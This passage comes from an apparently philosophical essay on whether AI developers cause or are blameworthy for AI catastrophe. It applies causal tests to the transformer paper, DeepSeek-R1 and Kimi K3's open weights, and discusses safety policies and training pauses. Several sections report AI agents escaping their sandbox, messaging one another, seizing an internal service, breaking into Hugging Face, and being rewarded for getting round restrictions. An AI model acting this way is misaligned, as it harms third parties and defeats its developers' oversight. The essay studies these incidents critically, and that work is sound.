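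The third is the release of a strong model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer can't take it back. The investor Tunguz reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. (DeepSeek published R1's weights too, but R1 matters here mainly as a release by a firm that was behind.)

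### Which outcome?

We could describe the outcome as a catastrophe at any time, or as a catastrophe by the end of 2030. We could also choose an earlier outcome, such as a dangerous capability being in wide use. Suppose this means that many people, including criminals, are running models that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

A dangerous capability can be in wide use without causing a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that how bad things get also depends on a system's autonomy and access to the outside world, on institutional safeguards, and on whether people keep the capacity to recover. A set of conditions sufficient for a catastrophe would have to include facts about most of these. So even if K3 helped put the capability into wide use, we would need to know much more to say that it helped cause a catastrophe.

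Whether a method made a difference can depend on which outcome we choose, even when we know all the relevant facts. Suppose a dangerous system would have cost $8 billion to train with older methods. Four groups then publish one method each, and each method halves the cost, so the system now costs $500 million. With only three of the methods, it would cost $1 billion. If the outcome is that a company with $1 billion to spend trains the system, no single method made a difference, although each belongs to a set of three that was enough. If the outcome is that a company with only $500 million trains it, all four were necessary. If the largest available budget doubles every year, each method makes the system arrive a year earlier, even if someone would eventually have built it without that method.

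Companies and lawmakers who define an AI catastrophe must choose whether to count only harm that wouldn't have occurred without a particular model. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) quotes a 2023 policy from the AI company Anthropic, which defined catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Read literally, this excludes a disaster that either of two models would have made possible. The paper also raises the related problem that several models might together be catastrophic even if each is below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

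A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) partly solves this. Its definition of catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths over twelve months from all of a single developer's models combined. But if one developer's models killed 60 people and another's killed 60 more in separate incidents, neither developer's total would reach 100.

### Running the tests

Under the but-for test, most advances don't count as causes of a catastrophe if it doesn't matter when the catastrophe happens. If somebody will eventually build a system that causes one, withholding R1 would hardly have prevented it. Withholding the transformer paper probably wouldn't have either, since other groups were also looking for better designs. The transformer's case is less clear if the question is whether a catastrophe happens by a certain date. If others would have needed three more years to find something as good, a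 catastrophe in 2029 might not have come until 2032 without the paper.

Under the NESS test, it doesn't matter whether someone else would have found the design. The paper passes because developers needed it to build the early language models, needed what they learned from those to build later ones, and so on up to the system responsible for the harm. If that system uses an unrelated design, the paper might still pass, because earlier models attracted the money that paid for the new system.

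R1 passes only if there is a causal route from it to the catastrophe. The most obvious route is through its users, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1's effect on competitors may matter more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the burden alone, although everybody benefits. If R1 led other companies to release their models sooner or test them less, it could be part of a set that was sufficient for those decisions. To establish this, we would need evidence about why the companies acted as they did.

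Releasing K3 could lead to harm more directly. Cloutier and colleagues think it can do many of the tasks, in coding and in acting on a user's behalf, that made Anthropic's models so profitable. If criminals carried out a catastrophic attack with K3, or with a model built from its weights, releasing K3 would be a cause of the attack. If they used only GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, releasing K3 would not be a cause, though it may have helped to make such models widely available.

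We can apply Nefsky's condition before any catastrophe happens by asking whether it could still fail to occur for lack of acts of the relevant kind. If the relevant acts are capabilities advances in general, the answer depends on whether progress could stop. Someone who is certain that it will continue must think that if we avoid a catastrophe, it will be because of better safeguards, not because there were too few advances. On that view, none of the three acts could help to cause a catastrophe at some time or other. But even if progress is certain, its speed isn't, so a catastrophe by 2030 could still fail to occur because too few advances had come by then.

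On the security account, we ask how much would have to change to prevent the outcome. If any one of four companies could build the dangerous system alone, all four would have to stop. A fifth capable company would raise the number to five. By publishing R1's weights and describing how it trained the model, DeepSeek may have increased the number of groups that would have to stop. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, increased that number much more.

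For a catastrophe by the end of 2030, the results are as follows:

| Act | But-for test | NESS test | Nefsky's condition | More secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the transformer | Passes only if others would have taken years to find something as good | Passes if the system responsible descends from transformers | Passes | Yes |
| Releasing DeepSeek-R1 | Almost certainly fails | Passes only if its users, its methods or its effect on competitors led to the catastrophe | Passes, if it counts as the same kind of act as advances by the leaders | Slightly |
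| Releasing Kimi K3's weights | Probably fails | Passes if the catastrophe came about through K3 or a model built from it | Passes, unless equally dangerous weights were already public | Yes, with the same exception |

### Rivals who were present and rivals who were waiting

The exception for K3 is important because K3 wasn't the only strong open-weight model. GLM-5.3 was also available by August 2026, and Tunguz reports that the Chinese company Alibaba previewed a model called Qwen 3.8 three days after K3 came out. Under these tests, a model counts as present once people can download it, and as only waiting while a rival is still preparing it.

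Suppose people use whatever strong weights they can download, and that K3 is enough to put a dangerous capability in wide use by December. The results then depend on the rival:

| A rival's equally capable weights | But-for test | NESS test | Nefsky's condition | More secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were already public | Fails | Passes | Fails | No |
| Were certain to appear in September | Fails | Passes | Fails | Only if we count it as possible for the rival to hold back |
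| Appeared in September, though the rival might have held back | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Were not on their way | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |

K3 passes the NESS test every time, because we can leave the rival out of the sufficient set. The third row is probably the most realistic when a rival is waiting. Without K3, the rival could have kept the capability out of wide use by holding back its own release, but it can't once K3's weights are public.

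The second row is like Certain Water, where a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart anyway. AI companies are far less reliable. They miss deadlines and change their minds about publishing weights, and a government might intervene. So the fact that somebody else was working on a similar model isn't enough to show that K3 was superfluous.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, handles substitutes differently. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broad category that includes large language models). The exclusion can therefore apply if the information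 is in a chemistry textbook, but not if it is available only from a rival's language model. A federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) contains the same exclusion. Neither text excludes information because somebody is about to publish it. Both define the risks that developers have to assess and report, so they don't settle whether a release causes a harm.

### How replaceable is one release?

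Nobody can observe what would have happened without K3, but Epoch AI, a research institute, has data on how quickly models overtake one another. It combines many benchmark scores into an index of how capable models are. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the leader has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

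So a model better than the current leader usually comes out before long. But these figures include cases where a company's new model overtakes its own old one, and those cases don't show how soon a rival would have reached the same level.

Open-weight models take longer to match the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. For cyberattacks and similar tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from 16 October 2026, of six to seven months, and lists GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on those tasks.

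These lags show that a company releasing strong weights usually isn't creating a new capability, since other companies offered something as good months earlier. But those companies offered it as a service and could refuse a request or close an account, so a closed model that does the same things is not a full substitute for K3. To find out how replaceable K3 was, we would have to compare it with other open-weight models. An average lag behind closed models doesn't measure how long the next comparable open-weight model would have taken.

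The data also come from a world in which the leaders released their models. Followers can copy a leader's methods, train models on its outputs, or raise money by pointing to its success. If OpenAI had never released o1, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to produce R1. So a four-month lag doesn't mean the world would have been only four months behind without the leader.

Even if we knew that withholding a release would delay all later progress by four months, we wouldn't know how much that would reduce the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe around the end of 2030 is 3% a year, a four-month delay lowers the chance of one by that date by about one percentage point. If it is 0.03% a year, the reduction is about a hundredth of a point. Epoch's data might help us estimate the delay, but not which of these rates is closer to the truth.

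This calculation assumes that nobody uses the extra time. If software companies spent it repairing flaws that the next model would have exploited, the delay could reduce the risk by more than calculated. But if the same catastrophe happened four months later anyway, the delay would make no difference to whether it occurs.

### Chip makers, teachers and later choices

If a chain of necessary steps can lead from the transformer paper to a catastrophe, similar chains can start much further back. Developers needed chips and money, and their engineers needed calculus teachers. Chip makers, investors and teachers therefore pass the NESS test as well. The test gives us no reason to cut off the chain at any particular number of steps or years.

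Nefsky's condition is more selective. Chips and money are both scarce enough that a lack of either might prevent a catastrophe by 2030. It is hard to imagine a lack of calculus teachers preventing one. So the condition excludes the calculus teacher, but it applies to the chip maker as much as to the company that trains the model.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives researchers a template that separates work that reduces existential risk directly, by acting on a particular hazard or failure, from work that reduces it diffusely, by acting on contributing factors. We can divide work that increases risk in the same way. Publishing the weights of a model that can write cyberattacks increases risk fairly directly, while the transformer and a new chip factory increase it diffusely. But a diffuse cause can have a much larger effect than a direct one, so diffuseness is no reason to stop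 calling the transformer a cause.

Other people's choices are a more familiar place to stop. Hart and Honoré thought that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, the law usually shouldn't treat an earlier act as the cause of it. If criminals use K3 to attack a power grid, this might clear Moonshot. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53, was less generous to developers. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, harm by an "intervening human actor" resulted from a developer's activities only if three things were true:

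- The activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety procedures.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reports that the final version dropped the first two requirements and adopted California's definition, under which a foreseeable risk of contributing materially is enough. This makes a large difference for open weights, because a company can foresee that some criminals will download them even if no particular attack is a probable consequence. But all these rules mainly limit whom the law holds responsible. On the NESS test, both Moonshot and the criminals would still be causes of the attack.

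If an AI system escapes its developer's control, it may cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to do harm between the release and the damage. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they can't choose to act otherwise. If they are right, the system isn't an intervening actor either, because what it does is no more a free and deliberate choice than the spread of a fire is.

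That brings the company that released the system closer to the harm, but not the people who published the transformer in 2017. Twelve years of other people's decisions about what to train, fund and release would still separate their paper from a catastrophe in 2029.

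## When is such a contribution to AI risk blameworthy?

The researchers who introduced the transformer probably did more to make an AI catastrophe possible than anyone at DeepSeek did, but it would be strange to blame them more. They were trying to build a better translation system. Whether people are to blame for a causal contribution depends on what they could foresee, what else they could have done, and why they went ahead.

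No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody is to blame for one. For now, people can only be to blame for adding to the risk, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Four conditions seem to matter:

1. *Foresight*: the agent knew, or should have known, that the act might help to cause serious harm.
2. *An alternative*: she could have done something else, at a cost that we can fairly expect her to bear.
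3. *No justification*: the act's benefits, or other good reasons for it, didn't make it the right thing to do.
4. *Lack of concern*: she went ahead because she cared too little about the people at risk.

None of these conditions comes from the NESS test or its rivals, and philosophers disagree about how to combine them. Torpman's conditions are close to the first two, while Gunnemyr and Touborg build their account around the fourth. Someone can meet one of the last two conditions without meeting the other. If a company releases a model purely for the money, but the release makes everyone safer, we can criticise its motives without blaming it for adding to the risk. Someone who does the wrong thing after careful and honest thought may have an excuse, even though she had no justification.

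### The three acts

Some people already worried about advanced AI in 2017, but the researchers who designed a faster translation system that year had little reason to think that they in particular were bringing a catastrophe closer. Publishing such work was also normal.

By January 2025, the warnings were much clearer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had compared AI's possible impact to that of the industrial revolution, and admitted that the company's founders weren't "confident it will go well". DeepSeek therefore had little excuse for not knowing about the danger. But R1 was behind o1, and how much it added to the risk is uncertain, so there is less to blame DeepSeek for.

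Moonshot's release of K3's weights is the strongest candidate for blame. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable", citing what his company's Mythos Preview model had revealed about cybersecurity. Moonshot therefore had reason to expect that criminals would use a strong model with public weights. The obvious alternative was to run K3 on its own servers, where it could refuse requests. Whether the release was justified depends on how much good the public weights do and whether equally dangerous weights were already available.

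### What could developers foresee?

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody told the models to attack another company. They did so while looking for ways to complete the tests.

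The technical report that OpenAI published alongside this account gives the dates:

- **26 May:** AI agents in training got onto the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team noticed an agent doing so, as well as agents leaving messages for one another.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that they didn't need to stop it.
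- **5 July:** Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down.
- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round their restrictions, which may have reinforced this behaviour.

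Warnings look clearer in hindsight, but OpenAI had a reasonable alternative. It had already interrupted the tests in early July and could have waited longer before restarting them. It is harder to say who was at fault. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen some of it in May. Perhaps no single employee knew enough to expect the break-in, even though the staff together did. If so, we could blame the company for failing to pass on what its employees knew, even if none of them deserves much blame individually.

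This break-in would not have happened without OpenAI's tests, so we don't need the NESS test to connect OpenAI to it. It matters here because developers can now foresee another escape. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", so it could not plausibly claim to be surprised if it happened again. Its competitors could not either, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests.

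A developer who expects a model to steal passwords may not expect it to kill anyone, just as someone who recklessly throws a stone may be unable to foresee that a flowerpot will fall on a stranger ten blocks away. But such deaths would be much less surprising than the falling flowerpot, because many people who fear an AI catastrophe are worried about models that get round their developers' controls.

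We can't use the incident to judge what Moonshot should have known when it released K3 on 16 July, because OpenAI didn't disclose its part in the attack until five days later. A developer that doesn't disclose such incidents also deprives its rivals of a warning. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI failed to report another incident, in May 2026, though unclear rules may be partly to blame.

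### A junior researcher, a research lead and a company

Suppose a junior researcher finds a way to make training 1% cheaper. Her research lead uses it in a new model, and the company releases the model. If the model causes a disaster, all three may pass the NESS test, but they don't meet the conditions for blame equally well.

The junior researcher may know that AI could be dangerous but not know what her company's monitoring tools have found. She can ask for different work or resign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic working on *pre-training*, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. When he left, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends.

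Coxon's case shows that a researcher can know about the danger and can leave, even before all his shares have vested. But leaving may be much harder for someone with children to support or a visa that depends on the job. Whether Coxon was to blame for his earlier work is a separate question, which depends on what he believed at the time. He called his remaining stake in OpenAI "blood money" and later promised to give its value to AI safety organisations. This promise would make sense as a way to repair some of the damage, and a person can owe repair without being to blame.

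A research lead usually knows more, and without resigning she can postpone a training run, order more tests or oppose a release. She resembles the senior officer who could have countermanded an execution but stayed silent. It is also less clear that the company could replace her with someone who would make the same decisions.

A company has the most alternatives. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Amodei called such delays costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that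 investors didn't expect the delay to ruin the company, though it is weak evidence about the long-term cost.

| | What they can usually foresee | What else they can do | When they seem blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | The general danger | Change projects or resign | If she knows the work is reckless, or avoids finding out, and could leave without great hardship |
| Research lead | The general danger and the results of internal tests | Delay a run, order tests, oppose a release | If she ignores a warning that she has the power to act on |
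| Company | Whatever its staff know, if they pass it on | Delay, restrict or cancel a release | If the benefits don't justify the risk, or it fails to find out what its own staff know |

The condition about concern is the hardest to apply to a company, because a company has no feelings. We can look instead at what its managers spend money on and what they do when safety conflicts with a deadline.

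### "Somebody else would have"

People who defend their work by pointing to their rivals may be making any of three claims. The *no-difference* claim is that things would have turned out the same without them. The *improvement* claim is that things will turn out better because they took part. The *no-blame* claim is that they have done nothing blameworthy. Someone can accept either of the first two claims and still reject the third.

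Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT, made the no-difference claim when he expressed regret about his life's work in May 2023: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). He said he consoled himself with this "normal excuse", so he may not have thought it cleared him of blame.

One reply in the forum discussion *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* is that Hinton is one of the few people who can't say somebody else would have done the work anyway. That may be right if we care about when the technology arrived. Somebody would probably have developed the same methods eventually, but if that had taken ten more years, the world would have had more time to prepare.

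Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s, when he could hardly have foreseen today's systems. This is a better defence than saying that someone else would have done his work. Parmy Olson, in *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, notes that AI reached humanlike abilities faster than experts had forecast, but she criticises Hinton for speaking up so late. The replacement excuse doesn't work well against that criticism, because few other people could have given a warning that attracted so much attention.

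Anthropic relies on the improvement claim. kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes the company's view that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to less careful developers. On this view, Anthropic makes no difference to whether powerful AI arrives but does make it safer when it arrives. These claims are consistent, but the improvement claim requires Anthropic to have some influence on the rest of the industry, and a company with that much influence may also speed up its rivals.

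There is some evidence on both sides. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports Anthropic's own assessment that its safety policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and that the laws SB 53 and RAISE later adopted the idea. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Neither shows how safe the industry would be without Anthropic.

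If the improvement claim is true and Anthropic acts on it, Anthropic may well have a justification. If the claim is false but Anthropic has good grounds for believing it, Anthropic has an excuse. But nearly any developer can believe that its competitors are worse, just as George the chemist could believe this of his rival. A company that stands to make a fortune if the argument is sound should therefore look for evidence against it and have people with no stake in the company check it.

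### A promise to pause if you are ahead

In its original policy, Anthropic had undertaken to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, as PC Gamer reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this with two commitments to delay:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
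- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't commit the company to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, though it adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

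The but-for test and the NESS test are most likely to give different answers when no commitment applies. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding back may prevent nothing, although releasing the model could still help cause a disaster. Suppose North and South each adopt this policy. If neither is ahead and neither can tell whether the other is careful, the policy commits neither to waiting, even if both would be much safer if both waited. The second commitment can solve this problem only if each firm can convince the other that its precautions are good.

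Anthropic says that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe", not that it would change nothing. Its reasoning is that less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force Anthropic into a very expensive pause, so it had an incentive not to find this.

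These are arguments for the improvement claim, not the no-blame claim. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "I take significant responsibility for this change." He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments. But he accepts that people could easily have thought it had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

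Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. If so, that is a reason to blame the company even if no pause would have prevented a disaster, because breaking a promise can be wrong without causing harm. The replacement excuse doesn't answer this charge, because nobody else could have kept Anthropic's promise.

The change also appears in a public statement that the Center for AI Safety published the day before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the statement accuses Anthropic of abandoning its safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than a thousand signatories. Many people are therefore willing to blame the company, but their number doesn't show that they are right to do so.

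Anthropic's six-week delay is more useful evidence. When Amodei announced it, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can therefore slow down for a while even if it doesn't have a large lead, so "we can't stop" doesn't justify going as fast as possible.

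### What the tests leave open

Suppose a catastrophe happens by the end of 2030. The accounts of contribution then have these implications for the three uses of the excuse:

| Case | But-for test | NESS test | Nefsky's condition | More secure? | Moral question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's research | Passes only if others would have taken years longer | Passes if the system responsible descends from his methods | Passes | Yes | How far ahead should a scientist look for dangers? |
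| A careful company at the frontier | Fails if rivals would have caused the catastrophe anyway by then | Passes if its models, methods or effect on rivals led to it | Passes for its advances | Its advances make it more secure, its safety work less | May a company add to a danger in order to reduce it overall? |
| A company that goes on after losing its lead | Fails if a rival's model would have been enough | Passes if its own model led to it | Passes while the rival might still hold back | Yes, if we count it as possible for the rival to hold back | Does a rival's willingness to go ahead excuse you? |

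None of the tests settles the questions in the last column. If people are to blame only for making things worse, a company that fails the but-for test is not to blame for continuing. If contributing knowingly and without a good reason is enough for blame, that company may well be to blame. People on both sides can accept the same causal facts, because their disagreement is about blame.

### The case against blaming anyone

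The same tests apply to the benefits of advanced AI, which may be enormous. If a cheaper training method belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for a catastrophe, it may also belong to a set sufficient for a cure for cancer. Delay can therefore also lead to deaths. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a delay pushed this benefit back by six weeks. About 115,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. If the delay also reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill eight billion people by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average. If the reduction were 0.001 points, it would save only 80,000, fewer than the 115,000 lost.

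Nobody can measure probabilities that small, and well-informed people disagree about much larger ones. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the expected harm from known misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what the developers intend) as "low". Coxon fears that highly dangerous systems will exist by the end of 2027. Both could be right, since the report covers Anthropic's models at the time and Coxon is talking about later ones. Someone who has good reason to think the danger is tiny doesn't show a lack of concern by continuing to contribute.

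This gives a sincere optimist a fairly good defence against blame, but it doesn't help a developer who tells the public that the danger is grave and then acts as if it were negligible. Also, not everyone who would die in a disaster would benefit from faster progress, and nobody has asked those who might die whether they accept the risk.

The other worry is that too many people would be to blame. Under these conditions, the calculus teacher is not to blame, because the harm was unforeseeable. It is harder to excuse a person who bought $1,000 of Anthropic's shares when it raised $81 billion. She could have read the company's warnings and invested elsewhere, and it is no defence that another investor would have bought the shares. If she is to blame, so are many customers, suppliers and pension savers, and telling them all this would not help anybody decide what to do.

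Her share of the blame might be tiny, though the earlier difficulties with dividing responsibility make it hard to say how tiny. In practice, it's more useful to ask who has the information and authority to stop something dangerous. On 27 June, that was a handful of people at OpenAI, who could have halted a test but advised against halting it. They may not be the most blameworthy people in the industry, or even blameworthy at all, given what they knew. But a company can tell its on-call staff in advance when to stop a test, and it has no comparable way to guide everyone who has ever bought its shares.

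## Can one help prevent an AI catastrophe without making a difference?

The inefficacy argument can also apply to preventing harm. A company that holds back a dangerous model may save nobody if its rivals go ahead, and its restraint may be unnecessary if enough of them also hold back.

### Which refusals save the fish?

In the polluted lake, 10 units kill the fish, and A, B, C and D are about to add 6, 4, 4 and 2 units. To save the fish, refusals have to keep more than 6 of the 16 units out of the water. No single refusal is enough, since even A's leaves exactly 10 units. But four pairs of refusals are enough:

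| Who refuses | Units kept out | Units still added |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 6 |
| A and C | 10 | 6 |
| A and D | 8 | 8 |
| B and C | 8 | 8 |

A *preventing set* is a group whose refusals are together enough to prevent a harm. The minimal sufficient sets for killing the fish were {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}, so a preventing set must include at least one person from each. B and D are not a preventing set, because A and C can still kill the fish without them.

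Each person belongs to at least one of the four pairs. So if all four refuse, each refusal passes the NESS test as a cause of the fish's survival, although the fish would have survived even if any one of them had polluted. If someone refuses while the others are still deciding, that refusal can meet Nefsky's condition too.

But if only D refuses, the fish die, and D's refusal is part of no completed preventing set. If D had polluted, D's 2 units would have joined B's and C's in a completed harmful set. If the other three also refuse, D's refusal helps to save the fish, and D's 2 units would not have killed any fish. Which act is futile therefore depends on what the others do. Most AI developers are going ahead, so a developer that refuses is more likely to be acting alone than one that releases a model.

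The number of refusals needed also depends on how easy the harm is to cause. Suppose five firms could each release a dangerous model:

| Releases that are enough for a disaster | Refusals needed to prevent it | Groups of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

In the first row, a single firm can cause the disaster, but preventing it takes all five. If four refuse and the fifth doesn't, the four have prevented nothing, though they are not among the causes of the disaster. Prevention is also harder because a preventing set has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, while a harmful set has to be complete only once.

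### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers held back several times in 2026, though never for long. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

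Whether the September pause prevented anything depends on which harm is meant. While it lasted, the pause was enough by itself to prevent another break-in by the models OpenAI was training, because a model that isn't running can't break into anything. But an 11-day pause could help prevent a catastrophe involving anybody's models by the end of 2030 only in combination with many other things.

OpenAI's use of the delay may matter more than the delay itself. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds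 of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In late September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nobody else could have released that model, so the replacement excuse doesn't apply to harms that only it would have caused. But about seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI spared its customers a dangerous model if the successor is safer, but only delayed the danger by seven weeks if it has the same faults. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* lists improvements mostly in coding, speed and price, which doesn't establish whether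 the successor is safer.

Anthropic's six-week delay is different because no incident led to it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay's main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Better security could help even if rivals used the six weeks to catch up, because theft of the weights is a separate route to disaster.

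Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knows when it had planned to start training. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had also told investors about a delay, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The lack of verification is a serious problem if preventing a catastrophe requires several companies to stop, because each has less reason to stop if it can't tell whether the others have.

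### Letters, pledges and resignations

A signature on a public letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, can help prevent a catastrophe only by influencing people who can hold back a model. Signing is like voting in an election where nobody knows how many votes are needed, or whether the winner will take office. If a company changes course because of the letter, each signature may have helped, even if the letter would have worked without that one.

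A pledge can do more, because it gives rivals evidence that they won't be acting alone. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Neither company promised to withhold a model by doing so, but evaluators inside both companies could tell each whether the other was keeping its promises, which would make a joint pause easier to agree on.

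A company can usually replace an employee who resigns. So when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, his public warning probably did more to slow AI development than the loss of his labour. But staying can be the more effective protest. The researchers whose concerns halted GPT-6.1 Astra could raise them because they worked at OpenAI.

### Which set does safety research belong to?

Safety researchers help to prevent a catastrophe in another way. A set of conditions sufficient for a catastrophe includes absences, such as the lack of a working monitor, just as the set sufficient for the house fire included the absence of a fire brigade. A researcher who builds the monitor prevents every set that includes its absence from being completed.

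Suppose a monitor and a network block can each stop a model from escaping on its own. If both work, neither makes a difference, but both pass the NESS test, like the two fires. It still makes sense to install both, because the second safeguard lowers the risk of an escape even if it turns out not to change the outcome. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, adding the second cuts the chance of an escape from 10% to 1%.

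Research that nobody uses isn't part of any set of actions that together prevent a catastrophe. During its September tests, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had already corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they hadn't released a new version, so for months the fix protected hardly anyone. The same could happen to a good method for aligning models if no developer adopts it.

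### When is the chance of success good enough?

Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, uses the NESS test to define a contribution, but he thinks people have an obligation to contribute to a good outcome only if:

1. their act raises its probability by enough
2. its total probability is high enough
3. they have adequate reason to believe this.

What counts as enough depends on the stakes and on how burdensome it is to act. People who have searched a shopping mall for an hour without success may stop looking for a lost teddy bear but not for a lost child, even if the chance of finding either is the same.

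Suppose three hikers each have half a bottle of water, and a dehydrated stranger will survive only if she gets all three. One hiker refuses, and nobody can change his mind. Hindriks thinks the other two then have no obligation to give her theirs, because their water can't save her. By the same reasoning, a company has no obligation to pause if its rivals will certainly cause the catastrophe anyway. With billions of lives at stake, even a small chance of preventing the catastrophe could create an obligation to pause, but there has to be some chance.

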